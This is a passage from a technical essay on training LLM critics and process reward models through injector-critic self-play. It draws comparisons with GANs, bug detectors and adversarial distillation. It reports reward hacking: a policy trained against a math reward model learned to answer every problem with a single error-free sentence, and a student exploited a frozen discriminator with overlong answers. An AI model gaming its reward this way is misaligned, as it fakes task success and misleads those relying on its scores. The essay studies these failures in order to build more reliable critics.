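An injector's detector could use the critic's internal representation of each error in the same way. But the list of common mistakes is short. Many natural errors are arithmetic slips, and an injector that loses reward for every repeated slip will move towards rare or contrived flaws. The critic needs to keep seeing slips so that it doesn't forget how to catch them. A novelty reward would therefore need to be combined with an opponent pool, so that the injector explores while the critic still practises on old errors.

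A simpler approach is to take the choice of error type away from the injector. SSR's best strategy did this in part by choosing at random between removing code and undoing old changes. SPC's injector already names one of five error types before it writes, so the loop could draw the type from a fixed distribution instead. Each edit's reward should then be compared with the average for its type. In the three-type example, a misreading that fools the critic would score 0.8 above the average for misreadings, whatever the win rate for faulty logic. The injector would learn to write better errors of every type, and no type would disappear for being harder to hide. The injector could still narrow within a type, so the types would have to be fairly fine-grained.

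### What the critic fails to learn

After the injector collapses, the critic can miss many natural errors even when its training results look good. Suppose the injector has reached the 96% share of faulty logic from the table, and the critic catches 95% of those errors but only half of the slips and misreadings. It then catches 93% of the injected errors, but only 59% of natural errors if those follow the original mix, in which 20% are faulty logic.

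APRM may show a real gap of this kind. Juneja and colleagues examined the errors their finished critic missed and found that it repeatedly accepted solutions that applied theorems without checking their conditions. In one example, a solver claimed that the infinite series with *n*th term (−1)^⌊√*n*⌋/√*n*, where ⌊√*n*⌋ means √*n* rounded down, converges by the Alternating Series Test. That test requires the signs to alternate from one term to the next, but here they change only at the square numbers, so the first three terms are negative and the next five are positive.

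The mistake is more serious than the paper suggests, because the series diverges. Each block of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2 in size, so the running total keeps swinging by about 2 and never settles. The solver's argument and conclusion were therefore both wrong, and the critic had approved the step. Juneja and colleagues are also wrong to say that the series converges conditionally. In the other example, the faulty use of Jensen's inequality described earlier, the conclusion was true.

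Juneja and colleagues suspect their injector struggled to produce errors of this kind, perhaps because an eight-billion-parameter model is too small. In their experiment with model sizes, a larger injector helped more than a larger critic, which fits that explanation. They suggest larger injectors expose the critic to a broader range of errors, but they didn't measure the range.

At least three other explanations are possible. The training steps came from MATH, which covers school subjects up to precalculus, so they would rarely use a convergence test, and the injector can only misapply a theorem that is already in the step or that it can add within the editing limits. The validity check may also have discouraged these errors, since it can miss an invalid argument that ends in the same formula as the reference. Finally, the critic may be too weak to recognise such errors, however often it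 practises on them.

A short experiment could separate the last explanation from the rest. A team could plant several hundred errors of this kind by hand, add them to the critic's training, and test it on new ones. If the critic learned to catch them, the loop had not been supplying them, but a more varied injector would not have helped if the critic still missed them. Juneja and colleagues give only two examples and no count of missed errors by type, so we can't tell how large this gap is compared with others they may not have noticed.

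## When the critic learns the injector's habits

Even when an injector plants varied, valid and difficult errors, the critic can learn to detect the injector's edits instead of the errors themselves. If every wrong step in its training is also a step that the injector has edited, detecting the edit works just as well as detecting the error and may be easier. A critic that relies on traces of editing scores well against its injector but misses natural errors, which have no such traces.

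### What the critic can notice instead of the error

In SPC, three solver models write the correct steps and one fine-tuned injector writes all the wrong ones, so a critic might tell them apart by phrasing alone. The wrong steps would also be longer if the injector explained more than the solvers do.

Edits can also leave local inconsistencies. Suppose a solver writes "12 rows of 7 tiles make 84 tiles, so half the floor takes 42", and the injector changes 84 to 74 but leaves the 42. The critic can reject the step because 42 isn't half of 74, without checking the multiplication. A student who really thought 12 × 7 was 74 would have gone on to write 37, and a critic that only looks for mismatches would approve that step.

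The next table shows how well a critic can score with this kind of shortcut, using an imaginary critic that has no mathematical ability, rejects every edited step and approves every other step.

| 100 training steps | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50 untouched correct steps, 50 injected errors | 100 |
| 50 untouched correct steps, 45 injected errors, 5 natural errors | 95 |
| 50 untouched correct steps, 40 injected errors, 10 harmless edits labelled "correct" | 90 |
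| 50 untouched correct steps, 25 injected errors, 25 natural errors | 75 |
| 25 untouched correct steps, 25 harmless rewrites, 50 injected errors | 75 |
| 50 harmless rewrites, 50 injected errors | 50 |

SPC's mix resembles the top row, because edits that fail its validity check never reach the critic. APRM's mix resembles the third row if 80% of its edits pass the check. Only in the bottom row does the shortcut do no better than guessing, which would also score 50.

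### The rewrite test

The direct way to look for this failure is to have the same injector rewrite correct steps without making them wrong. A critic that judges correctness should approve the rewrites as often as it approves the originals. Let *A* be the share of untouched correct steps that it approves, *R* the share of harmless rewrites, and *E* the share of injected errors. The part of its reaction that comes from the editing is

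$$\frac{A - R}{A - E}$$

If the critic approves 90% of untouched steps, 60% of harmless rewrites and 10% of injected errors, the result is (90 − 60)/(90 − 10) = 30/80, or about 38%. A result of 0 means editing alone doesn't lower the critic's approval rate, and 1 means the critic rejects harmless rewrites as often as injected errors.

A loop like SPC's already produces material for the test. About four in five of the first injector's edits failed to defeat the solver, and many of those must have been harmless. Some will be real errors that the solver recovered from, so the team should keep only edits after which the solver does as well as before. But those may be the lightest edits, which would make the test too easy. Asking the injector to reword a step avoids that problem but may leave out the traces that appear only when it attempts to plant an error. Using both kinds and having a person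 check a sample would be sensible.

Neither SPC nor APRM reports this test, but SPC's published figures allow a rougher comparison between the critic's recall on its current injector's errors and its recall on natural ones. The first critic caught 79.4% of valid injected errors and 74.2% of the natural errors in the PRM800K test set. After one round, the new critic caught 86.8% of the new injector's errors and 86.1% of the natural ones, which suggests it had learned more than its injector's habits. But on DeltaBench, which has long solutions from reasoning models, recall on natural errors fell from 64.0% to 49.3% over the same round, and the gap between recall on injected and natural errors widened from 15 points to 38.

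### A critic that becomes too quick or too slow to object

Training against an injector can also change how readily the critic objects, as the shift in SPC's recall on PRM800K suggested.

Signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion. Imagine that the critic gives each step a suspicion score and objects when the score passes some cut-off. Suppose the scores of correct steps follow a bell curve, and the scores of wrong steps follow another with the same spread and a higher centre. The distance between the two centres, measured in units of the spread, is

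$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of wrong steps the critic rejects, *F* is the share of correct steps it rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the cut-off changes *H* and *F* together but does not change *d′*.

The table applies this to the recall figures that Chen and colleagues report for each round. Half the steps in each benchmark are wrong.

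| Benchmark | Round | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps caught | All steps rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 0 | 67.8% | 74.2% | 53% | 1.11 |
| PRM800K | 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 63% | 1.32 |
| PRM800K | 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 51% | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench | 0 | 45.9% | 64.0% | 59% | 0.26 |
| DeltaBench | 1 | 68.4% | 49.3% | 40% | 0.46 |
| DeltaBench | 2 | 68.2% | 52.8% | 42% | 0.54 |

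The critic's skill rose in every round on both benchmarks. The share of all steps it rejected rose from 53% to 63% on PRM800K but fell from 59% to 40% on DeltaBench. These shifts are too large to be due to chance, since PRM800K has 1,341 steps of each kind and DeltaBench has 771.

Critic 1 and critic 2 both started from critic 0, so the return to 51% on PRM800K in round 2 doesn't show that critic 1 recovered. The two critics ended up with different cut-offs, which suggests that the cut-off depends on details of the training data that nobody was controlling.

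One such detail is the proportion of wrong steps. The team meant to start training the critic on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, but after discarding faulty critiques they had 9,400 correct and 12,400 wrong steps left. They don't report the proportion for the self-play rounds.

The critic can also learn how subtle the injected errors are, which can make it worse as the injector improves. Suppose scores for correct steps centre on 0 and scores for injected errors centre on 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, the best cut-off is 1, and the critic rejects 16% of correct steps. If the injector improves until its errors centre on 1, the best cut-off drops to 0.5, and the critic rejects 31% of correct steps. If natural errors still centre on 2, the critic now catches 93% of them instead of 84%, but the average of its recall on natural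 errors and on correct steps falls from 84% to 81%.

This would explain the shift on PRM800K but not the one on DeltaBench. Perhaps the critic learned what injected errors look like in short, tidy steps and found nothing similar in the rambling text of a reasoning model. Or critic 0 may have been treating rambling text as a fault, and training on the work of three different solvers may have corrected this. Running the rewrite test on steps in DeltaBench's style could help decide between these two explanations.

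The cut-off matters more in practice than in these benchmarks, because most real work is correct. On PRM800K's balanced steps, about 75% of critic 2's objections are justified. If only one step in 20 were wrong and both recalls stayed the same, about 14% would be justified, or about six false alarms for every real error it caught.

### Injected and natural bugs in code

Researchers training bug detectors met both problems years before anyone trained language models as critics in this way. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduced BugLab, an early injector-critic loop. The injector receives a Python function and either leaves it alone or makes one small change from a fixed list, such as swapping two arguments or replacing one variable with another. The detector must find and undo the bug, or report that there is none. The injector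 learns from whichever of its sampled changes the detector handled worst.

The team tested two network designs, a graph neural network (GNN) and a transformer called GREAT. They used random bugs planted in functions from packages kept out of training, and 2,374 real bugs that developers had fixed in published packages. They also ran the detectors on the fixed versions of the real code, which almost certainly had no bug.

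| Design and training | Random bugs repaired | Real bugs repaired | Fixed code recognised as bug-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, random injector | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| GNN, trained injector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| GNN, trained injector and harmless rewrites | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |
| GREAT, random injector | 63.9% | 20.6% | 52.5% |
| GREAT, trained injector | 64.0% | 24.0% | 28.6% |
| GREAT, trained injector and harmless rewrites | 65.3% | 23.2% | 48.2% |

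Training the injector helped the detector repair three more real bugs in every hundred but made it much worse at recognising correct code. This suggests that the cut-off shifted towards flagging more code as buggy, but the detectors also got better at telling buggy code from correct code. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all cut-offs, rose from 0.108 to 0.160 for the GNN and from 0.117 to 0.140 for GREAT. The bell-curve example predicts both changes when errors get subtler.

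Artifacts probably explain part of the gap between 70% on random bugs and 26% on real ones, but not all of it. The GNN located 96.1% of randomly planted wrong assignment operators, such as "+=" in place of "=", but only 20.0% of the real ones. Allamanis and colleagues attribute this to how common plain "=" is. A randomly planted "+=" will also often add to a variable that has no value yet, which is the same sort of local inconsistency as the tiles example. The team also suspects that developers catch most bugs of this kind while testing their own code, so the real ones in the set are those that escaped notice and would be hard for any detector.

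The injector also overproduced some kinds of bug. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of its bugs but 11.9% of the real ones, and wrong literal values (a 0 for a 1, say) made up 12.4% against 3.7%. The team inspected 1,000 warnings that their best model had raised on popular packages. Of these, 19 pointed to real bugs, and most of the false alarms concerned literals. Many literals in real code are just settings, such as how often to retry a download. Changing one isn't necessarily an error, but the injector had trained the detector to flag them anyway.

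He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, examined two causes of the gap, one after the other. They trained a classifier to spot wrongly used variables, with equal numbers of correct programs and programs containing a random bug. It was close to perfect on new programs made the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub, recall fell by 56% and precision by only 7%. Precision fell to 3% when they also added a large amount of correct code to imitate real repositories, where by one estimate there are about 2,000 correct programs for each buggy one.

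The mismatch between planted and real bugs sharply reduced recall, and the rarity of real bugs sharply reduced precision. A better injector didn't remove either problem. A graph neural network trained on bugs that BugLab's trained injector had chosen lost performance in a similar way.

CriticGPT is the encouraging case, because practice on planted bugs also made it better at finding natural ones. Two features of its training may explain the difference. First, people planted the bugs, which allowed more variety than a fixed list of changes. Second, McAleese and colleagues rewarded the whole written critique, judged by raters who often knew what the bug was, so a critic that detected tampering without naming the flaw would have received little reward. SPC's critic also writes a critique, but its reward depends only on the final verdict.

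The contractors who reviewed code in that study caught fewer planted bugs than the models, but without a model's help they also made fewer comments, and reviewers who comment more will find more bugs.

### Reward models that follow the style of an argument

These older detectors were small networks. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two newer families of process reward models for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They had GPT-4o change either the wording or the logic of existing solutions. A second check confirmed that the reworded versions kept the same mathematics, and people reviewed every pair whose reward had moved by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in reward for the seven-billion-parameter versions.

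| Change to the solution or the question | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question altered, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models ignored rewording, as they should. Their detection of broken logic was uneven, and Skywork barely reacted to an invented assumption. (On unrelated questions the paper contradicts itself. Its text describes Skywork as the stricter model, while these averages make it the more lenient.)

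Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," a sentence that contains no mistake.

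The low accuracy means less than it seems to, because these are hard competition problems for a model of that size and it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them correctly. A version of the rewrite test is more useful. On new problems, the trained model's solutions averaged a reward of 0.641, against 0.246 for the untrained model's. After GPT-4o reworded the trained model's solutions, their average fell to 0.472. The rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

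Rewording lowered the score of an ordinary solution by about 0.02 and that of a solution optimised against the reward model by 0.17. The first figure comes from a larger model, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a critic could pass the rewrite test on ordinary work and fail it on text that another model has optimised to score well with it. In an injector-critic loop, the test should therefore use the current injector's own rewrites and be repeated as the injector changes.

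The study shows that a reward model can score well at judging mathematical steps while relying partly on style. A critic with this weakness could come to rely on an injector's artifacts in the same way. Nobody trained these reward models against an injector, though, so the study can't show that injectors cause the weakness.

### The same problem in image generators

In 2020, Tero Karras and colleagues studied a related failure, discriminator overfitting, in GANs trained on few images. The discriminator memorises the real images it trains on, so it begins to score unfamiliar real images much as it scores generated ones, and the generator stops getting useful feedback. One of their measures takes the gap between the discriminator's average output on training images and on held-out real images, and divides it by the gap between training images and generated ones. The rewrite ratio above has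 the same form, with harmless rewrites in place of held-out images.

To remedy this, they applied the same random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the real and generated images before the discriminator saw either, so it could no longer use the changes to tell the two apart. The equivalent for a critic is to pass correct steps through the injector too, as in the bottom row of the table of training mixes.

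BugLab tried a mild version of this. Before the injector chose its bug, it renamed variables, deleted comments, flipped comparisons (turning "a < b" into "b > a") and swapped the branches of if-statements. With GREAT, recognition of fixed code recovered from 28.6% to 48.2%. With the GNN, it stayed at about 33%. A fixed list of mechanical changes doesn't reproduce the traces a trained injector leaves, so this mixed result is weak evidence either way.

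### Breaking the link between editing and error

Adding only a few natural errors to the training mix does little to fix this. If five of every 100 steps contain natural errors, the hypothetical critic that only spots edits still judges the other 95 correctly, so learning anything else can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

The order of training may matter more than the proportion. He et al. trained first on about 147,000 pairs of correct and artificially broken functions, then on 626 real bugs among nearly 119,000 correct functions. They report that leaving out either phase, or merging the two, made the detector worse. All or most of the full method's precision on their real-bug test set carried over to the latest versions of open-source projects. The second phase also used a loss that gives little weight to easy examples, so one that the model classifies correctly with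 90% confidence counts for a hundredth of its usual weight.

SPC trains in the opposite order, starting with the natural errors in PRM800K and finishing with injected ones. A KL penalty and a second loss term hold the critic near its starting point, which may be why its skill on natural errors kept rising. A last round of training on natural errors after the self-play would take little compute and could also reset the cut-off.

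Training on pairs that differ only in correctness counters the shortcut more directly. He et al. added a loss term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of a correct function and its broken version. The two functions often differ by a single token, and without the loss term the model sometimes had trouble telling them apart.

Pairs have limits, however. The classifier that lost so much recall had also trained on programs with small planted changes, which left hardly any style to detect. It lacked practice on the kinds of mistakes programmers make. In SPC, a solver writes the correct solution in each pair and the injector writes the wrong one, so the two differ in authorship as well as correctness. The injector would have to write both to remove that difference.

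### Errors that nobody planted

Another approach is to collect errors that a model makes by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to add a new feature to a project. Whenever the new code broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they also told the agent to plant bugs deliberately.

The by-product bugs were harder for Claude Sonnet 4, which fixed 41.4% of them and 54.6% of the deliberate ones. When a language model sorted the bugs by type, the by-products were distributed much like real bugs, while most of the deliberate ones involved shared or corrupted state. The deliberate bugs were this narrow at least partly because the instructions told the agent to plant bugs of that kind and listed ways to do it. The by-products were less realistic in size. The average change that introduced one was 4,376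 tokens across 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens and 1.3 files for a deliberate bug and 394 tokens and 1.2 files for the real issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Sonwane and colleagues then trained bug fixers. A 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on other bugs solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on solutions to 1,200 deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%, while the same amount of training on by-product bugs raised it to 51.9%, about ten more problems out of 500, averaged over three runs. A 14-billion-parameter model fell from 41.1% to 40.4% with the same by-product data. The gain was therefore small and appeared only in the larger model, although reinforcement learning on the by-product bugs did help the smaller one a little, bringing it to 42.2%.

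Artifacts are also less of a problem for a fixer, since it knows that there is a bug. For a critic, bugs that arise as by-products of adding a feature could have a larger advantage that this experiment didn't measure. The same agent, following the same instructions, sometimes adds a feature without breaking anything. If those successful changes served as the correct examples, the critic couldn't judge correctness from authorship or the presence of an edit. BugPilot as published loses this advantage because it asks the agent to keep changing the code until a test fails.

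*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes a self-play loop that saves the repairer's failed attempts and gives the broken programs back to it as new bugs. The loop stops after one such repeat, to avoid bugs that overlap with existing ones. An injector-critic loop for mathematics could do the same with the solver's own wrong solutions, but it would have to find the first wrong step in each.

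### Several injectors, or the model's own mistakes

Training against several injectors should make any one injector's habits less useful to the critic, and there is some indirect support for this. When Allamanis and colleagues trained their detector several times, the confident but baseless warnings differed between copies, which suggests that each copy had picked up its own habits. Averaging five copies raised the share of real bugs located slightly, from 33.5% to 34.4%. Sonwane and colleagues got their best result, 54.6%, by combining by-product bugs with two older collections, but that model also trained on about 9,000 solutions instead of 7,000, so variety may not be the reason.

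A critic could also learn each injector's habits separately. To find out, researchers can train it on errors from, say, three injectors and test it on a fourth built on a different base model. If recall is much lower on the fourth injector's errors at similar difficulty, the critic has learned to recognize the injectors' habits as well as the errors themselves.

The remaining option is for the critic to practise on mistakes that a model makes as it trains. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors introduced by people, or sampled from an earlier version of the model, no longer match the current model's errors. Bao, Yu and colleagues train one model to solve problems and critique its own solutions at the same time, so the errors are always current. The model gets more reward when its corrections succeed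 more often after it reads a critique, and it loses reward for critiques that invent faults.

The method beat the best alternative by 5.40 points with one seven-billion-parameter model and 3.66 points with another. Those gains come from the whole method, including the new rewards, so we can't tell how much current errors contributed. The penalty for invented faults is still worth copying because it directly discourages the critic from objecting too readily.

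Natural errors of this kind don't reflect an injector's habits because no injector made them. But they get rarer as the model improves, and nobody is searching for the ones the critic would miss, as the injector was meant to do. Sonwane and colleagues expect the same problem with by-product errors once coding agents stop breaking tests. They suggest having the weaker model that is being trained write the features instead.

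## How far the comparison with generative adversarial networks holds

Many of the remedies for cycling, collapse and artifacts come from GANs, so their usefulness for an injector and critic depends on how similar the two kinds of training are. A GAN's generator learns to imitate a fixed dataset using its discriminator's gradients, and both networks usually start from random weights and train for a long time. The published injector-critic loops differ on all of these points, and each difference makes a different GAN result less applicable.

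### A validity check instead of a data distribution

In theory, GAN training ends when the generator matches the data it imitates and the best discriminator can only guess. The data also define mode collapse, because a researcher can count the kinds of real image the generator leaves out. An injector has no target distribution to match. The validity check is applied to one edit at a time, and nothing in the game sets how many errors should be arithmetic slips and how many should be faulty logic. Any pressure towards variety has to come from the critic's learning or from a term the developer adds to the training objective.

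The target also determines what the discriminator learns. In adversarial distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher from the teacher's text alone, while a discriminator learns to tell the two apart and supplies the student's reward. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best discriminator's score for a response *y* is

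$$\log \frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

Here τ(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities of *y* under the teacher and the student, and *c* depends only on the prompt. The best discriminator changes whenever the student does, which helps to keep the two models adjusting to each other.

The proof assumes that the teacher and the student both give every response some probability, but correct steps and injected errors never overlap if the validity check is sound. A single critic that approves every correct step and rejects every error is then the best reply to any mix of injected errors. GAN instability results therefore apply to an injector and critic only to the extent that the critic is imperfect, as it is in the two-type game.

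In a GAN, the generator stops learning when the discriminator is perfect, so some remedies weaken the discriminator. Weakening a critic in the same way would make the product worse, because the critic is what the developer is trying to build.

### Scores instead of gradients

An injector gets only scores from its critic, because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through. This matters for two standard GAN remedies, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation.

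Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, use two gradient penalties, one on real samples and one on generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real}}\,\|\nabla_x D\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{generated}}\,\|\nabla_x D\|^2$$

Both flatten the discriminator's output around the samples, so that it doesn't push a generator away once the generator is right. Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, rescales the discriminator's weights to limit how fast its output can change. An injector never receives the slope of the critic's output, so these methods have no direct counterpart for the injector. A developer could apply them to the critic, using the numerical vectors that represent its input text. But they discourage sharp changes in output, and a critic has to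 change its verdict sharply when 2/9 becomes 1/4.

A KL penalty is a closer counterpart to *R*₁. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's slope is *ψ*, so *R*₁ is *γψ*²/2. The two-type game has the same form if the critic is penalised by *γb*²/2 for deviating from an even split. The critic's update becomes *b*′ = *b* + *h*(2*a* − *γb*), and the squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied on average by 1 − *hγ* + 4*h*² per step. The spiral turns inwards if *h* is below *γ*/4. With *γ* = 0.08, the combined strength of APRM's KL penalty and entropy bonus near an even split, the limit is 0.02, compared with about 0.04 when the penalty applies to both models.

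The *R*₁ and *R*₂ penalties damp the rotation without moving the GAN's equilibrium, because they are zero there. A KL penalty is instead zero at the model's starting behaviour, so it shifts the equilibrium towards that behaviour.

### Pretrained models and short runs

A GAN's generator starts by producing noise, which the discriminator easily rejects. Language models start with fluent text, so the discriminator should be less likely to overpower them early in training. But this advantage was not enough for Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the method that Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

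Before adversarial training starts, GAD spends one pass through the data fine-tuning the student on the responses of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and training the discriminator on the same data. Chi and colleagues scored the students on a scale where 50 means GPT-4o rates their answers level with its own reference answers. A seven-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with both steps, 49.7 without its own fine-tuning, and 49.0 without the discriminator's initial training. The last score is about the same as the 49.2 it reached from fine-tuning alone, without adversarial training. SPC's fine-tuning on labelled steps is a similar preparation.

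The published loops are also short by GAN standards. Huang and colleagues compared versions of their image generator after the discriminator had processed five million real images. If each of APRM's 5,000 steps uses four examples, the whole run uses about 20,000 examples.

Whether APRM trains for long enough to cycle depends on how far each update moves the models' behaviour, which no one has measured. In the two-type game with APRM's turns of five updates, play would complete about 40 loops in 5,000 updates with a step size of *h* = 0.05, but less than one with *h* = 0.001. The theorems on endless cycling and average behaviour may therefore describe APRM well or hardly at all.

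The dynamics of generative adversarial networks can't describe loops with only two rounds. SPC ran two, and so did Wang and colleagues, who restarted every role from its initial weights in each round and trained it on successful examples from both. In the round-based example of an opponent pool, the pool made no difference until round 3, so a team that stopped after two rounds would have seen no benefit.

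Adversarial distillation also stops far from equilibrium. In one GAD run by Ma and colleagues, the discriminator picked out the teacher's response 89% of the time on average over 748 updates, compared with the 50% expected if the student matched the teacher. Overpowering, invalid wins and artifacts can all appear within a round or two, as overpowering did in the lopsided second round of SPC. At current loop lengths, these problems are probably more pressing than cycling.

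### Shared weights and rewards that overlap

A GAN's generator and discriminator are usually separate networks, and the theory assumes that each player updates only its own parameters. That assumption fails in *Hide and Seek with LLMs* and several of the related loops, where one model plays both roles.

A small change to the two-type game shows one possible effect. Let *a* = *u* + *εv* and *b* = *v* + *εu*, where *u* and *v* are the underlying parameters and *ε* measures the overlap. The injector's payoff pushes *u* at a rate of −2*b* and the critic's pushes it at 2*εa*. Adding these, and doing the same for *v*, gives

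$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2(1-\varepsilon^2)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1-\varepsilon^2)\,u$$

This is the same rotation as before, with its speed multiplied by 1 − *ε*². With *ε* = 0.5, a full turn takes a third longer. In this simple case, sharing weights slows the cycling but does not stop it unless the overlap is complete, when the two gradients cancel and the model stops learning.

The general-sum rewards that Juneja and colleagues emphasise make less difference, because the two sides' interests are still opposed on real errors. Common interests would matter more. In the game Wang and colleagues designed, the prover and the helpful critic both win when the prover corrects a wrong solution, so theorems about opposed players don't cover that pair.

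### When GANs wrote text

Researchers tried to train GANs on text well before they trained large language models against each other. In SeqGAN, which Lantao Yu and colleagues published in 2017, a small recurrent network wrote sentences and received a discriminator's score for each finished sentence as its reward. Because one score gives little information about any single word, SeqGAN completed each partial sentence several times and averaged the scores. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator to predict the next word of real text, which is ordinary likelihood training. They found that stability depended heavily on the balance between generator and discriminator updates.

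The SeqGAN paper includes a test in which another network supplied the "real" text, so the true probabilities were known. SeqGAN's output fitted those probabilities better than the output of a generator trained by likelihood alone.

In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Massimo Caccia and colleagues disputed the general case for text GANs, arguing that many comparisons measured the quality of the text but not its variety. Any language model can trade one for the other by changing its sampling temperature, since a lower temperature makes likely words even more likely. When they compared models across the whole range of temperatures, ordinary likelihood training beat the GANs they tested at every balance of quality and variety. It also took less computation and was easier to tune.

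A similar baseline for an injector would be to have an untrained model propose many edits and keep only those that pass the validity check and that the critic fails to detect. Training an injector is worthwhile only if its errors improve the critic more than these edits do.

### Learned discriminators for large language models

GAD revived the idea with pretrained models and beat likelihood training on every model and test set in its main comparison. Its lead with the seven-billion-parameter student was 1.6 points on the main test set. Ma and colleagues later used GAD to train a student from the same starting model, and its average lead over likelihood training was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under their three judge models. Both teams measured quality at a single sampling setting, a practice Caccia and colleagues criticised. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, GAD concentrated on the parts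 of the teacher's distribution that the student could reach, so it may lose some variety.

GAD's evidence on stability is more useful. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such drift when the discriminator kept learning. In their experiments, a discriminator about twice the student's size gave slightly worse results than one of equal size. However, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score and an acceptable length, which could hide some instability late in training.

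GAD trains its discriminator *D* with the loss −log σ(*D*(teacher) − *D*(student)), where σ is the sigmoid function and the teacher and student respond to the same prompt. *D* therefore only has to score the teacher's response higher than the student's, not classify each one as real or fake. A three-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 on the main test set with this loss and 47.9 with the standard GAN classification loss.

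*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic compares each answer with an expert's and tries to pick out the expert's. The critic can also declare a tie. An earlier version of the critic judged answers one at a time, but as the policy improved, its verdicts moved closer to guessing, and the noise made training unstable.

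The critic earns 1 for a right choice, and in the best validation runs it earned 0.55 for a tie, so it does better to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earned 0.6 for a tie, a steady reward instead of the random 0 or 1 it would get from a guessing critic. The two payoffs add up to 1 after a definite verdict and 1.15 after a tie, so the game is general-sum by design.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. Each result has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

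| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

The store of past answers made the largest difference, while the gap between shared and separate models could easily be noise.

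In the newest of these methods, Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of such a store by replacing half of each discriminator batch in GAD with recent student responses from a pool of 4,096, changing nothing else. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 comparisons across two student models, three judges and four test sets, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. The comparisons share prompts, so they aren't independent, but three paired runs per student make the result fairly reliable.

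In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses also varied less, and it fell below 50% once instead of six times. The pool covers only about 16 of the 748 steps, which suggests that smoothing over the last few updates can help even without a long memory. The theory explains less than the experiment does, because it assumes that the pool reduces the noise in the reward by more than the bias it adds, and then concludes that the total error falls.

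No injector-critic team has published a comparison this clean. But that comparison measures the student and gives little evidence of whether the discriminator became a better judge, which a critic's developer would need to know.

The pairwise critic transfers less well. It solved a problem that arises when the policy matches the expert, which doesn't happen here because an injected error never becomes a correct step. Showing a critic the original beside the edit would also make its task much easier than judging real work, which comes with no correct version. A model that scores one step at a time could still train on such pairs, but its scores would be defined only up to the constant *c* in the formula above, which differs from prompt to prompt. The scores could therefore rank two versions of a step but would not establish a cut-off between right and wrong.

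Pairwise judgement suits a critic that chooses among several answers. When RARO's critic ran a knockout tournament among 16 answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 53.6%.

### What image GANs settled on

For a time, the best image GANs were unstable to train. Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan found in 2018 that their large model, BigGAN, eventually collapsed during training. Constraining the discriminator could prevent this, but it made the images much worse. With the *R*₁ penalty at its usual strength, a standard measure of image quality fell by 45%. So they let the model collapse late in training and kept a checkpoint from before the collapse.

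A team training an injector and a critic can do the same if it measures how well the critic finds natural errors. BigGAN's collapse was obvious from its images, but a critic can get worse at finding natural errors while its results against the injector improve.

By 2025, Huang and colleagues could train without most of the usual tricks. They combined *R*₁ and *R*₂ with a loss that compares each generated image with a real one, an idea that *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) had developed for GANs in general. They tested the parts on the set of 1,000 digit combinations described earlier:

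| Loss | Penalties | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | *R*₁ only | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | *R*₁ only | Training diverged |
| Standard | *R*₁ and *R*₂ | 693 |
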